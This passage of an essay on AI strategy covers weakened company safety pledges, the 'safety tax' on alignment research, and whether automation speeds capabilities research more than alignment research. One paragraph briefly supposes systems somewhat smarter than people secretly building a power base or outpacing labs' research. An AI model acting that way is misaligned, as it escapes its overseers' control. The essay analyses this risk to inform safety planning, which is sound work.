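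The record so far mostly supports him. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The *Index* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached certain danger levels, and that some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. The highest grade for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very powerful AI, was a D+. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option to slow down or pause, but only if rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify.

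These pledges are about stopping development, not about how companies divide research labour, so they are only indirect evidence about whether companies would keep to a fixed share. A more direct example is OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute to its Superalignment team, which was trying to build an automated alignment researcher. The team complained that it never received that compute. If a company breaks a public promise of a fixed share while racing its rivals, outsiders have little reason to rely on a share it hasn't promised.

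### The safety tax

How much alignment research a company must do also depends on when AI speeds up each field. One writer on AI strategy uses the term "safety tax" for the investment developers must make in safety to keep a technology from causing a disaster. Most technologies, such as solar panels, can't do research on themselves, so their own progress has little effect on the tax. AI can do research on both its own abilities and its own safety, so the tax can rise or fall depending on which kind of research it learns to do first.

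Suppose, for illustration, that safe development requires one unit of alignment progress for every ten units of capabilities progress, and that each researcher in either field produces one unit a year. About 9 percent of researchers would then need to work on alignment. If AI made capabilities researchers ten times as productive but alignment researchers only three times as productive, that share would rise to 25 percent. If the gains were reversed, it would fall to about 3 percent.

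The January forecast describes a similar danger, in which AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold in 2030 but doesn't do the same for alignment research until 2032. In those two years, capabilities researchers would do work that would once have taken 20 years, while alignment researchers would do little more than two years' worth.

The same writer expects the tax to be highest when AI is somewhat more intelligent than people. A system about as able as a person would struggle to build a power base or to match a leading AI company's research in secret. By the time systems are vastly more intelligent than people, developers should have learned a lot about building them safely, probably with help from earlier systems. In between, systems would be powerful enough to be very dangerous, but nobody would yet have a well-tested way of making them safe.

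One field is also most likely to get ahead of the other in that middle period, when AI might be superhuman at some kinds of research and poor at others. Before then, people do most of the work of automating research, so no field can get very far ahead. Afterward, AI can speed up almost any field, and progress depends mainly on where people choose to use compute. Alignment could in principle get ahead first, but capabilities research is more likely to because it has better measures of success.

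The writer suspects that this advantage will be temporary. A system that understands a subject deeply enough might judge ideas well without a simple score, and its judgement could serve as a benchmark. One reader doubted that AI would become good at philosophical questions by default, because at the time it was improving faster in subjects with clear answers. The reader gave superintelligent AI only a 30 or 40 percent chance of being competent enough at philosophy to avoid a catastrophe, even if it was trying to do what people wanted. If the reader is right, alignment theory could remain hard to judge throughout the period when the tax is highest.

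Human-steered text generation would have to do most of its good while people can still add something to what programs do alone. In chess and Go, a person and a program together could for a time beat either one alone, until programs became so strong that people had nothing left to add. Research may go through a similar period. If a theorist uses a language model during that period to find a better definition of deception, automated researchers could still use the definition years later, when companies most need it and theorists are too slow to keep up. The definition would be much less useful if it arrived after automated researchers had already scored thousands of methods against a worse one.

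Better AI might also help companies and governments reach agreements and check that others are keeping them, which would make it easier for companies to devote a large share of their research to alignment. A company that had to raise that share from 5 to 25 percent would probably hesitate to do it alone, but might agree if its rivals had to do the same.
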